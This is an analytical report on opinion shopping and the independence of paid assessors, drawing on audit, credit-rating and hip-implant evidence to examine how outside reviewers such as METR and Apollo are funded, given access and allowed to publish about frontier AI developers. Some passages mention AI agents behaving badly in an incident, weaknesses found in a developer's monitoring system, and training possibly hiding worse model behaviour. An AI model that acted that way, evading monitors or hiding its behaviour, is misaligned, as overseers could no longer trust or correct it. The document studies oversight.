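For years, US researchers thought that opinion shopping did not work. They compared the last opinion from a company's old auditor with the first opinion from its new one and found that the new opinions were generally no more favourable. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) used UK data to challenge this comparison.

Suppose, for example, that a company had a 30% chance of an unfavourable opinion last year, and its business has since got worse. This year the chance would be 60% with its old auditor and 40% with a new one. Switching therefore lowers the chance by 20 percentage points, but a comparison with last year would suggest that the switch failed, because the chance rose from 30% to 40%.

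Lennox therefore needed to estimate the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision, which nobody could observe. He used data on companies that kept their auditors and companies that changed to predict how likely each was to get an unfavourable opinion from its existing auditor and from a new one. The difference between the two predictions was a highly significant predictor of which companies switched. When he left out the companies that kept their auditors, as the earlier studies had done, the evidence of shopping disappeared.

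The UK did not require companies to notify the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors. US companies had to disclose a change promptly, along with any recent disagreements with the auditor, which should have made shopping harder to hide. But when Lennox applied the same method to US auditor dismissals from 1996 to 1998, he found shopping there too, and estimated that it motivated 17% of the dismissals.

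Lennox inferred the 17% from a statistical model, because companies don't announce that they are shopping. A company might move to a cheaper auditor that happens to be more lenient, and his model could count this as shopping. The behaviour of audit committees makes his interpretation more convincing. These committees of company directors are supposed to oversee the hiring and firing of auditors, and they were more likely to disapprove of the dismissals that the model classed as shopping. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that had disapproved. Lennox could not tell whether managers had pushed them out or they had resigned because they did not want to be associated with the dismissal.

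Later research has mostly had similar findings. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US rules on auditors' independence after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Compliance Week reports on a study of more than 11,000 financially distressed companies between 2004 and 2012, which found that even after the Act, such companies could shop for an auditor less likely to raise concerns. The study also linked shopping to lower audit quality and a greater likelihood of reporting failures. According to The Trusted Professional's *Study*, other researchers found more shopping where audit firms faced more competition, and again found that late dismissals were more likely to succeed.

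The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes evidence that companies shop more for favourable opinions on their internal controls when investors are unusually optimistic. The researchers thought these companies were taking advantage of the optimism.

Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied Lennox's method to Spanish companies over an unusually long period. They found that companies successfully shopped by switching audit firms, but found no sign that they did so by getting a different partner within the same firm, although earlier research had found this in China. The AI equivalent of changing partners would be a developer keeping the same assessor but asking for a different lead reviewer. A public announcement naming only the organisation would not reveal this.

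### The fake hip implant

Researchers studying financial audits have to infer what companies wanted from an auditor, but in 2012 investigators looking into medical devices recorded what certifiers were willing to offer a customer.

In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration, assesses whether a company should be able to sell a medical device. As Cohen (2012) explains in *Notified bodies*, the European Union instead delegated this task to certifiers called notified bodies, which manufacturers paid. There were 78 of them, and a manufacturer needed approval from only one to sell its device across Europe.

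The BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant called the Changi TMH, based on a real metal-on-metal hip that the manufacturer had recalled on safety grounds. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), undercover reporters presented the implant to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. Medindia reports that the file disclosed tests in which the implant had produced potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, but that the implant still passed.

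Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes provisional approvals in Slovakia and the Czech Republic. A representative of one certifier told undercover reporters that the certifier was on the side of the manufacturers, not the patients. That certifier's fee depended on whether the device passed. In Turkey, which could also approve devices for the European market, two certifiers reportedly said they would loosen their requirements to speed up the process. In *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012), reporters posing as representatives of a Chinese company discuss a European licence with a certifier in Seoul.

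The certifiers disputed some of this. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that one, ITC, said it had complied with the law, and that another, SGS, said it would have found the problems with the hip in its technical review and refused approval. SGS may well be right, but a manufacturer with 78 certifiers to choose from can avoid SGS and needs only one that would miss or excuse the problems.

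The investigation established that a manufacturer could find a lenient certifier by asking around, and that some certifiers competed for business by offering an easier process. Everyone relied on the same European mark, so a surgeon had little reason to notice which certifier had granted it. The investigation does not show how often real manufacturers shopped for certifiers. The reporters went looking for lenient ones, and a provisional approval is not a final certificate. Unlike the reporters, a real manufacturer would also have to consider lawsuits from injured patients.

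### Does reputation keep assessors strict?

If a system that a lenient assessor approved causes a disaster, readers may stop trusting the assessor's opinions, and developers will then have no reason to pay for them. An assessor that wants to stay in business for decades should therefore refuse to approve bad safety cases, even when refusing loses it a customer.

Some evidence supports this argument. A former Moody's executive described the agency's track record in 1995 as its "bread and butter". Becker and Milbourn cite Covitz and Harrison's finding that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and Standard & Poor's between 1997 and 2002. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its customers after Enron collapsed.

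Becker and Milbourn tested how rating quality changes when a new competitor reduces the profits an agency can expect from a good reputation. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the rating of US corporate bonds when a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how the two established agencies responded between 1995 and 2006.

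Their ratings were more generous where Fitch had a larger share. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the effect fell to about one firm in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. The effect was larger for firms with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

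The ratings also became less informative. Agencies divide firms into "investment grade", which are supposed to be fairly safe, and "speculative grade". In one analysis, speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years in industries where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share. The link between ratings and the interest rates investors demanded also weakened.

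Becker and Milbourn rule out shopping as the explanation for this. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated essentially all US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid, so a firm could not suppress a bad rating by going to Fitch. Firms with disappointing ratings seemed more likely to seek one from Fitch, but that would make the established agencies' ratings look lower where Fitch was active, which is the opposite of the overall pattern. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition most likely weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations, because future business was worth less to them. Concern for reputation can therefore fail to protect the quality of ratings even where customers have little power to shop.

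Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else about those industries might have affected both its growth and the ratings. Becker and Milbourn checked several such explanations, including growth in borrowing and profits, and found no support for them. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used another method to control for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

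Who the competitor is may also matter. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS appears to have rated relatively leniently to win business, and regulatory pressure reduced the temptation to do so. In insurance, a study that Becker and Milbourn cite found that ratings improved when a second agency entered a market that had only one. The evidence does not justify a general rule that more assessors make opinions worse.

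Reputation works best when customers find out quickly who was wrong. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose work competition seems to have improved. Analysts make short-term predictions, and the investors who use them pay for them indirectly. Rating agencies assess bonds that may take 10 or 20 years to mature, and the companies that issue the bonds pay for the ratings.

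AI assessors are closer to rating agencies in both respects. In the earlier illustration, an assessor with a miss rate of 0.4 that reviews 100 safety cases will approve eight flawed ones, and one with a miss rate of 0.7 will approve 14. If each flawed case carries a 1% chance a year of a serious accident and all the approved systems stay in use for ten years, the chance of at least one accident is slightly more than 50% for the better assessor and about 75% for the worse one. Even after a decade, readers could easily mistake the worse assessor for the better one.

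Even when failures come to light, the penalty can be small. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of only $745,000. He adds that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because few would be left. He also doubts that AI customers will always demand strict assessors. Someone who buys a building does not want it to burn down, but a company that buys an AI product may bear only a small part of the harm it could cause, and may even see a minimal safety check as a sign that the developer is concentrating on features.

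Assessors can earn a reputation faster by publishing their reasoning. When METR found a serious flaw in Anthropic's survey of its employees, readers could see this without waiting for an accident. An assessor that regularly publishes specific, checkable objections can show within weeks that it is careful. This requires permission to publish, and it works better for flaws in an argument than for flaws in private evidence.

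A reputation for strictness could also attract developers with good cases. In the illustration, a favourable opinion from an assessor with a miss rate of 0.1 justifies 98% confidence, compared with 85% for a miss rate of 0.7. If strict assessors never rejected sound cases, a developer sure of its case would choose a strict assessor, and readers could treat the choice of a lenient one as a warning. But strict assessors may also reject more sound cases, and AI developers often cannot be sure that their own cases are sound. A cautious but honest developer might therefore avoid the strictest assessor for much the same reasons as a dishonest one.

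### What is known about shopping for AI assessors

The evidence shows more clearly that AI developers can shop for favourable assessors than that they do. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually choose their assessors and negotiate the terms privately. Several proposed laws would keep this arrangement. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to plans under which governments would license private verifiers but developers would typically select and pay them. Its argument concerns incentives under future rules and does not show that any developer has shopped for a favourable opinion.

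In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues classify auditors by who appoints them. They describe auditors chosen by the company under examination as "lenient for re-selection", and those appointed by a public body as having reason to do good work if they want another appointment. They took these idealised types from research on auditing and used them alongside case studies of nine other audit regimes, but did not measure how lenient AI assessors are. Scholl likewise argues from the history of rating agencies and accountants, and does not report a case of an AI developer going from one assessor to another in search of approval.

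Some developers' actions are compatible with shopping but have an innocent explanation. OpenAI set a 14-business-day limit for METR's recommendations on gpt-oss-120b, which narrowed the review, but OpenAI was preparing a release and may simply have wanted advice it could use.

Anthropic's record with METR counts somewhat against the suspicion that developers replace their critics. METR published strong criticism of Anthropic's claims about automated research in the spring, and Anthropic later let METR carry out a longer and more intrusive assessment. A company engaged in the crudest form of opinion shopping would have chosen another assessor. But METR had agreed each time that the risk was low, so Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to invite back an assessor that rejected its main conclusion.

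Lennox's method would be difficult to apply to AI safety cases. He could compare many companies with published audit opinions, including some that had changed auditors. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, their reviews differ in scope, and a developer may end a review without announcing that it took place. Even complete records of published opinions would omit conversations in which a developer sounded out assessors it never hired.

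The hip investigation's approach would be more practical. Researchers could write a safety case with a serious hidden flaw, present it to several assessors as an ordinary commercial enquiry, and record what each offered before signing a contract. They would learn which assessors promised a quick or easy review and how much their offers differed. To find out whether developers take advantage of such offers, someone would also need the developers' records of which assessors they approached and why they chose the one they did.

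## Fees, access and publication rights in AI assessments

A developer has less need to shop around if its current assessor is inclined to be lenient. An assessor may hope for more work, need continued access to unreleased models, or like the people it deals with every day. Any of these can influence its opinion without the developer asking for anything.

### How dependence affects judgement

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro model the choice a rating agency faces when a security turns out to be worse than its issuer hoped. The issuer pays only if it accepts the rating, so an honest bad rating may earn the agency nothing. An inflated rating earns the fee, but if the security fails and investors notice, the agency loses future business. The agency therefore inflates the rating when the fee is larger than the future business it expects to lose. In the model, agencies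 inflate ratings more in booms, partly because fewer securities fail and investors have fewer chances to detect an inflated rating.

An AI assessor can face a similar choice even if its fee doesn't depend on the verdict, because an unwelcome opinion may end the relationship. In a rough adaptation of the model, leniency pays when:

qV > dR

V is the relationship's value to the assessor, and q is how much an unfavourable opinion would raise the chance of losing that relationship. R is the damage to the assessor's reputation if readers discover that it was lenient, and d is the chance that they will.

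Suppose an assessor's relationship with a developer is worth $5 million, with $1 million from fees and $4 million from studying models the assessor could not see elsewhere. If an unfavourable opinion raises the chance of losing the relationship by 30 percentage points, the opinion has an expected cost of $1.5 million. If exposure as lenient would cost $20 million and has a 5% chance of happening, leniency has an expected cost of $1 million, so the assessor gains by being lenient. Refusing the fee would not change this, because an unfavourable opinion would still have an expected cost of $1.2 million in lost access. But if the assessor published its reasoning, and this raised the chance of exposure to 10%, the expected cost of leniency would be $2 million and the assessor would no longer gain from it.

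In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found evidence of this kind of leniency in the ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities that pool many debts and divide the income into slices with different levels of risk. Slices with the top rating from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than slices with only one rating. If issuers had merely shopped for the more generous agency, the slices with two ratings should have been safer, because they had satisfied both agencies. The agencies had also adjusted ratings upwards, beyond what their own models supported, when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. These adjustments helped to predict later downgrades.

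The researchers could detect this because they could compare each agency's final rating with the output of its own model. AI assessors seldom have such a benchmark. If an assessor gradually accepted weaker evidence from a developer it often worked with, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the assessor had lowered its standards or the evidence had improved.

Few assessors would consciously weigh up the money in this way. Dependence is more likely to influence close calls, such as whether a weak test leaves a claim unsupported or merely deserves a reservation. In the earlier illustration, an assessor with a miss rate of 0.4 objects to 12 of the 20 flawed safety cases. Suppose five of those 12 are close calls and the assessor gives the developer the benefit of the doubt each time. Each decision might look defensible, but the assessor's miss rate would rise to 0.65, and a favourable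 opinion would justify 86% confidence instead of 91%.

Assessors' social ties and career hopes could affect the same borderline judgements. Elizabeth Barnes of METR says it has to compete with frontier developers for staff. Some of these people may later want a job at a company they have assessed. But METR has a good reason to hire them, since developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of model training that few people outside the companies can follow.

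### Who pays the assessors

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models. Some decline, but OpenAI does not name them. It also promises that no payment depends on the results, which rules out an arrangement like that of the medical device certifier whose fee depended on a pass. An assessor paid a flat fee may still have a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be hired again the next year.

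METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation of the Hugging Face attack among them, so OpenAI did not pay for the report on its own incident. METR does accept access and "tokens", meaning free use of models for which companies would otherwise charge by the amount of text processed.

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for work including risk assessments and incident investigations. The cheapest AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, so METR could do a good deal of work before it needed a developer's money. But donors can have their own interests. AVERI's funders, for example, include employees of frontier AI companies.

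Commercial assessors may have other business with the developer. In September, Anthropic announced that its first "embedded" assessor, meaning one that works inside the company, would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote the developer's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. Even if Faculty's fee were small, a harsh report could put Accenture's larger relationship with Anthropic at risk.

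According to a report by The Information, relayed by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four organisations it chose in November, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it did not sell. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is not desperate for OpenAI's money, but an assessor's owners may still hesitate to offend a company that has considered buying them out.

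### Access as a form of payment

An assessor that takes no fees can still need the developer's permission to do its work. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and the free computing power it receives give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the organisation's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. METR wanted formal arrangements and access commitments but did not yet have them.

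Developers can also affect the quality of an assessment by how much time they allow. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but got four and reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that assessors often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

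Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, says the work is so rushed because the companies hold all the bargaining power. If SecureBio had refused the short schedule, OpenAI might have released Astra without SecureBio's tests, and SecureBio would have learned less about a model it wanted to understand. An assessor's main protection is its willingness to refuse the work, but it loses more by refusing if it cares about the risk it was going to study.

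The Hugging Face investigation gives the clearest evidence that concern about future access has influenced what assessors write. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they spent six days there over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

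OpenAI also commented on the report before publication. METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, but said that, apart from redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They disclosed that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

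This concern was about everyone's access, and it was reasonable, because an unusually harsh report might persuade another company to investigate its next incident alone. But it could soften a report as much as a selfish motive would. It did not stop METR and Redwood from publishing facts that embarrassed OpenAI, including the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. Readers cannot know how the report would have read if METR and Redwood had not needed to consider future invitations.

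### Approval before publication

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One excerpt requires assessors to submit research to the company "for review and approval in writing" before they publish it. It also treats everything an assessor produces with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor might need OpenAI's permission to tell readers about the restrictions. OpenAI said it reviews assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy.

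METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these teams would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

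The approval process for an earlier METR report, on GPT-5, seems to have done little harm. Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions removed details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions.

A right to block publication can mislead readers even if the assessor never softens an opinion. In the earlier illustration of 100 safety cases, suppose that an assessor approves 88 and rejects 12, all of which are flawed. If developers block the 12 unfavourable opinions, readers see 88 approvals and 12 developers with no published opinion. Now suppose that another 100 developers, with the same share of flawed cases, never hired an assessor. Readers would see 112 developers without an opinion and could not tell which had been rejected. They would put the chance of a flaw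 in any of these cases at about 29%, although all 12 rejected cases are flawed. The approvals would be as informative as before, but the public would no longer be warned about the rejected cases.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what assessors could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some assessors had progressed by 8 October.

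Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it had made clear to familiar assessors that they would control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models work and built a relationship with it. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The contract excerpts from a year earlier gave OpenAI a broader right than redacting confidential information.

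The companies' main worry is that an assessor's staff could take trade secrets to a competitor. Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed having employees watch embedded assessors, and stopping assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might prevent leaks, but would also learn which records the assessors found interesting. Stopping assessors from working at two companies at once would keep them from comparing the two firsthand.

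An assessor can reduce the risk of leaks in other ways. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its researchers can open transcripts only from models they are authorised to see, and a central list limits which programs its computers can run. Attackers nevertheless stole a METR access key for public models in 2026, and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The companies' worry is therefore plausible, but good security addresses leaks more directly than control over an assessor's conclusions does.

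The hardest disputes concern information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a commercially valuable training method might make a model more capable but also make its reasoning harder to monitor. When it can, METR at least examines decisions about how much of this information to make public. In reviewing the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) compared the redacted and unredacted versions and judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria.

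### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic described three tiers of access for outside assessors. At the lowest tier, an assessor investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle tier, the assessor receives more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the assessor may publicly challenge. At the highest tier, the assessor has similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee.

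Only METR is at the highest tier, even though it publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research in May. Reuters reports that six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its own practices.

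Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This may be as valuable as the computer access, because employees may mention problems that are not documented or that an outsider would not think to search for.

SecureBio, which is at the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished. Testing a new partner on a small job before trusting it with more secrets is sensible, but the prospect of better terms also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic during the review. Written conditions for promotion to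 a higher tier, such as good security and accuracy, would weaken this incentive.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms for all developers that included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the assessment into three subjects. The first is the developer's internal incidents and whether its training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. The second is whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected. The third is how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

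Employees may speak more openly in private interviews if managers do not know what was said. Timely publication matters because a developer could otherwise delay an unwelcome report until after a release. METR promised to describe the scope, access and other limits of its work at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI methods, had already signed a public letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

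### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likened its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. An assessor might want similar access because someone on site for months can follow a decision as it develops, ask about a change the day it happens, and notice when practice differs from the official process.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks Anthropic's arrangement compares poorly with bank examination. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures built up over decades. METR's six people have an employee's access, but they face the volume of documents that a whole company produces. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up and to leave some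 things unexamined. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive, and said companies rarely give outsiders such access voluntarily.

Krell is right that six people cannot check everything. But six people working full time for four months would put in 24 person-months, compared with three to four for the six part-time reviewers of DeepMind's case. That could be enough to answer a few well-chosen questions, provided nobody reads the results as an audit of the whole company.

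Rotating staff also limits dependence, because a bank examiner who spends years with the same managers may come to see problems as they do. METR could rotate its own staff, but each newcomer would need months to understand Anthropic's systems, and METR has few people to spare.

A bank examiner works for a regulator. The bank does not choose the examiner, cannot end the examination, and may face penalties for withholding records. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and agreed the terms with it, and METR cannot order Anthropic to fix anything. However, METR can publish its findings, while bank regulators generally keep findings about individual banks confidential. The public therefore gets more information than it would from a bank examination, but has less assurance that anyone will act on it.

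### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent assessors would have "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November are narrower. Apollo's is the one with the most published detail:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | No fixed term reported | Four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
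| Excluded material | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest others |
| Control over findings | No veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions; Apollo can explain the effect |

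UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data just because it could make the company look bad. The promise is useful, but Apollo would find it hard to enforce. If OpenAI withheld a training record on security grounds, Apollo could report the gap but might have no way to check whether security was the real reason.

Under a stricter rule for conversations with employees, Apollo cannot publish what it learns unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

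This protects OpenAI from a rumour or an honest mistake, and a careful assessor would want to check the engineer's story anyway. It also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories. Readers would learn something from a series of refusals, but much less than Apollo learned from the engineer.

The other three agreements have different purposes. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and take samples from the model at different stages of training. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs on its models late in training.

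Goodfire will study what happens inside models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a report written mainly to help the developer's engineers differs from an opinion on whether the developer's claims are true.

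OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under September's White House Accord. thezvi thought that plausible, but worried that OpenAI had left Altman's promise out of its announcement because it was backing away from the promise.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made more specific objections in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show, for example, that engineers had doubts about a test before managers approved it. They could also contain trade secrets and private matters unrelated to safety, so a company has some reason to limit access.

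OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. She and Von Arx could both be right, because Apollo may see more of one training run than any outsider has before but still be unable to follow up a remark about another run.

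### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Assessors can learn from employees only if employees feel safe talking to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak said his managers told him they were firing him for how he communicated with METR, but that they gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post included in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

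Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied doing. In their open letter, the three researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang said she was fired for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

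OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside assessor. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had uncovered a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private, and said it does not fire people for raising concerns.

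Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee can break a rule about confidential information while doing a job that requires him to share some of it, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against a critic. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would show whether this happened. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz thought most outsiders discussing the case believed the researchers, but accepted that OpenAI might have legal, ethical or practical reasons not to explain itself.

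The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the statement was weak evidence of what the company would do.

Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR, but later events suggest that it did not. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. In November, OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR. METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. It may have had nothing more to add, but it also had a reason to keep quiet because it needs OpenAI's cooperation.

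Even if OpenAI had good reasons that it cannot explain, its other employees still do not know where the limits are. The letter therefore also asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Apollo's agreement answers part of that request, because staff on the approved list know that they may talk to Apollo. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who knows about a failed safeguard but is not on the list may therefore have to let the company know before telling Apollo.

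## Rules on conflicts of interest, contracts and disclosure

Accountants, inspectors and product testers usually work for clients who chose them, and their professions have rules to stop that choice from deciding the result. The rules are meant to protect both independence in fact, which is actual freedom from influence, and independence in appearance, which is the absence of ties that would make an informed outsider doubt that freedom. Nobody can inspect an assessor's motives, so the rules mostly restrict ties that outsiders can check, such as fees, shares and previous jobs. An assessor could therefore follow every rule and still be lenient with a developer it likes.

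### Fees, shares and other business

The simplest rule forbids fees that depend on the result. It blocks a direct reward for a favourable opinion, but assessors can still hope for future work and access. In the earlier example of a $5 million relationship, that hope was enough to make leniency profitable.

An assessor who owns shares in the developer loses money if a harsh report lowers their price, even if the developer offers and threatens nothing. With $1 million of shares, the assessor would lose $50,000 from a 5% fall. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose any they own. Some holdings are hard to avoid. Many frontier AI companies are part of stock market indices, so an auditor with an ordinary index fund may own a little of the client. Former employees of a private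 company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

A cap on income from one client limits how much an assessor can lose by offending that client. In other professions the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, a firm that earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for two years running has to consider having an outside accountant review its work. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to give up the client.

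AI assessors would find these limits hard to meet because they have few possible clients. An assessor that charged $1 million for an audit would need $9 million of other income to stay within a 10% cap, or about $5.7 million to stay within a 15% cap. If all its clients were frontier developers paying the same fee, it would need at least ten of them under the 10% cap and seven under the 15% cap. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in May 2025. If each of those hired one assessor a year, only one assessor could meet the 15% cap with income from this work alone, since a second would have at most five clients.

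Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, and note that firms could also work for smaller AI companies or do other kinds of work. Donations could fill part of the gap, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls them unpredictable and insufficient. Developers' worries about secrecy make the problem worse, because a cap pushes assessors to work for many competing developers, while each developer has reason to prefer an assessor that works for none of its competitors.

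Large accounting firms could easily meet any cap on the share of an assessor's income that comes from a developer, because a $1 million audit is a tiny part of their income. A cap also doesn't address assessors' dependence on developers for access. METR would meet the cap because it takes no fees for its risk assessments, but it needs developers' permission to do much of its work.

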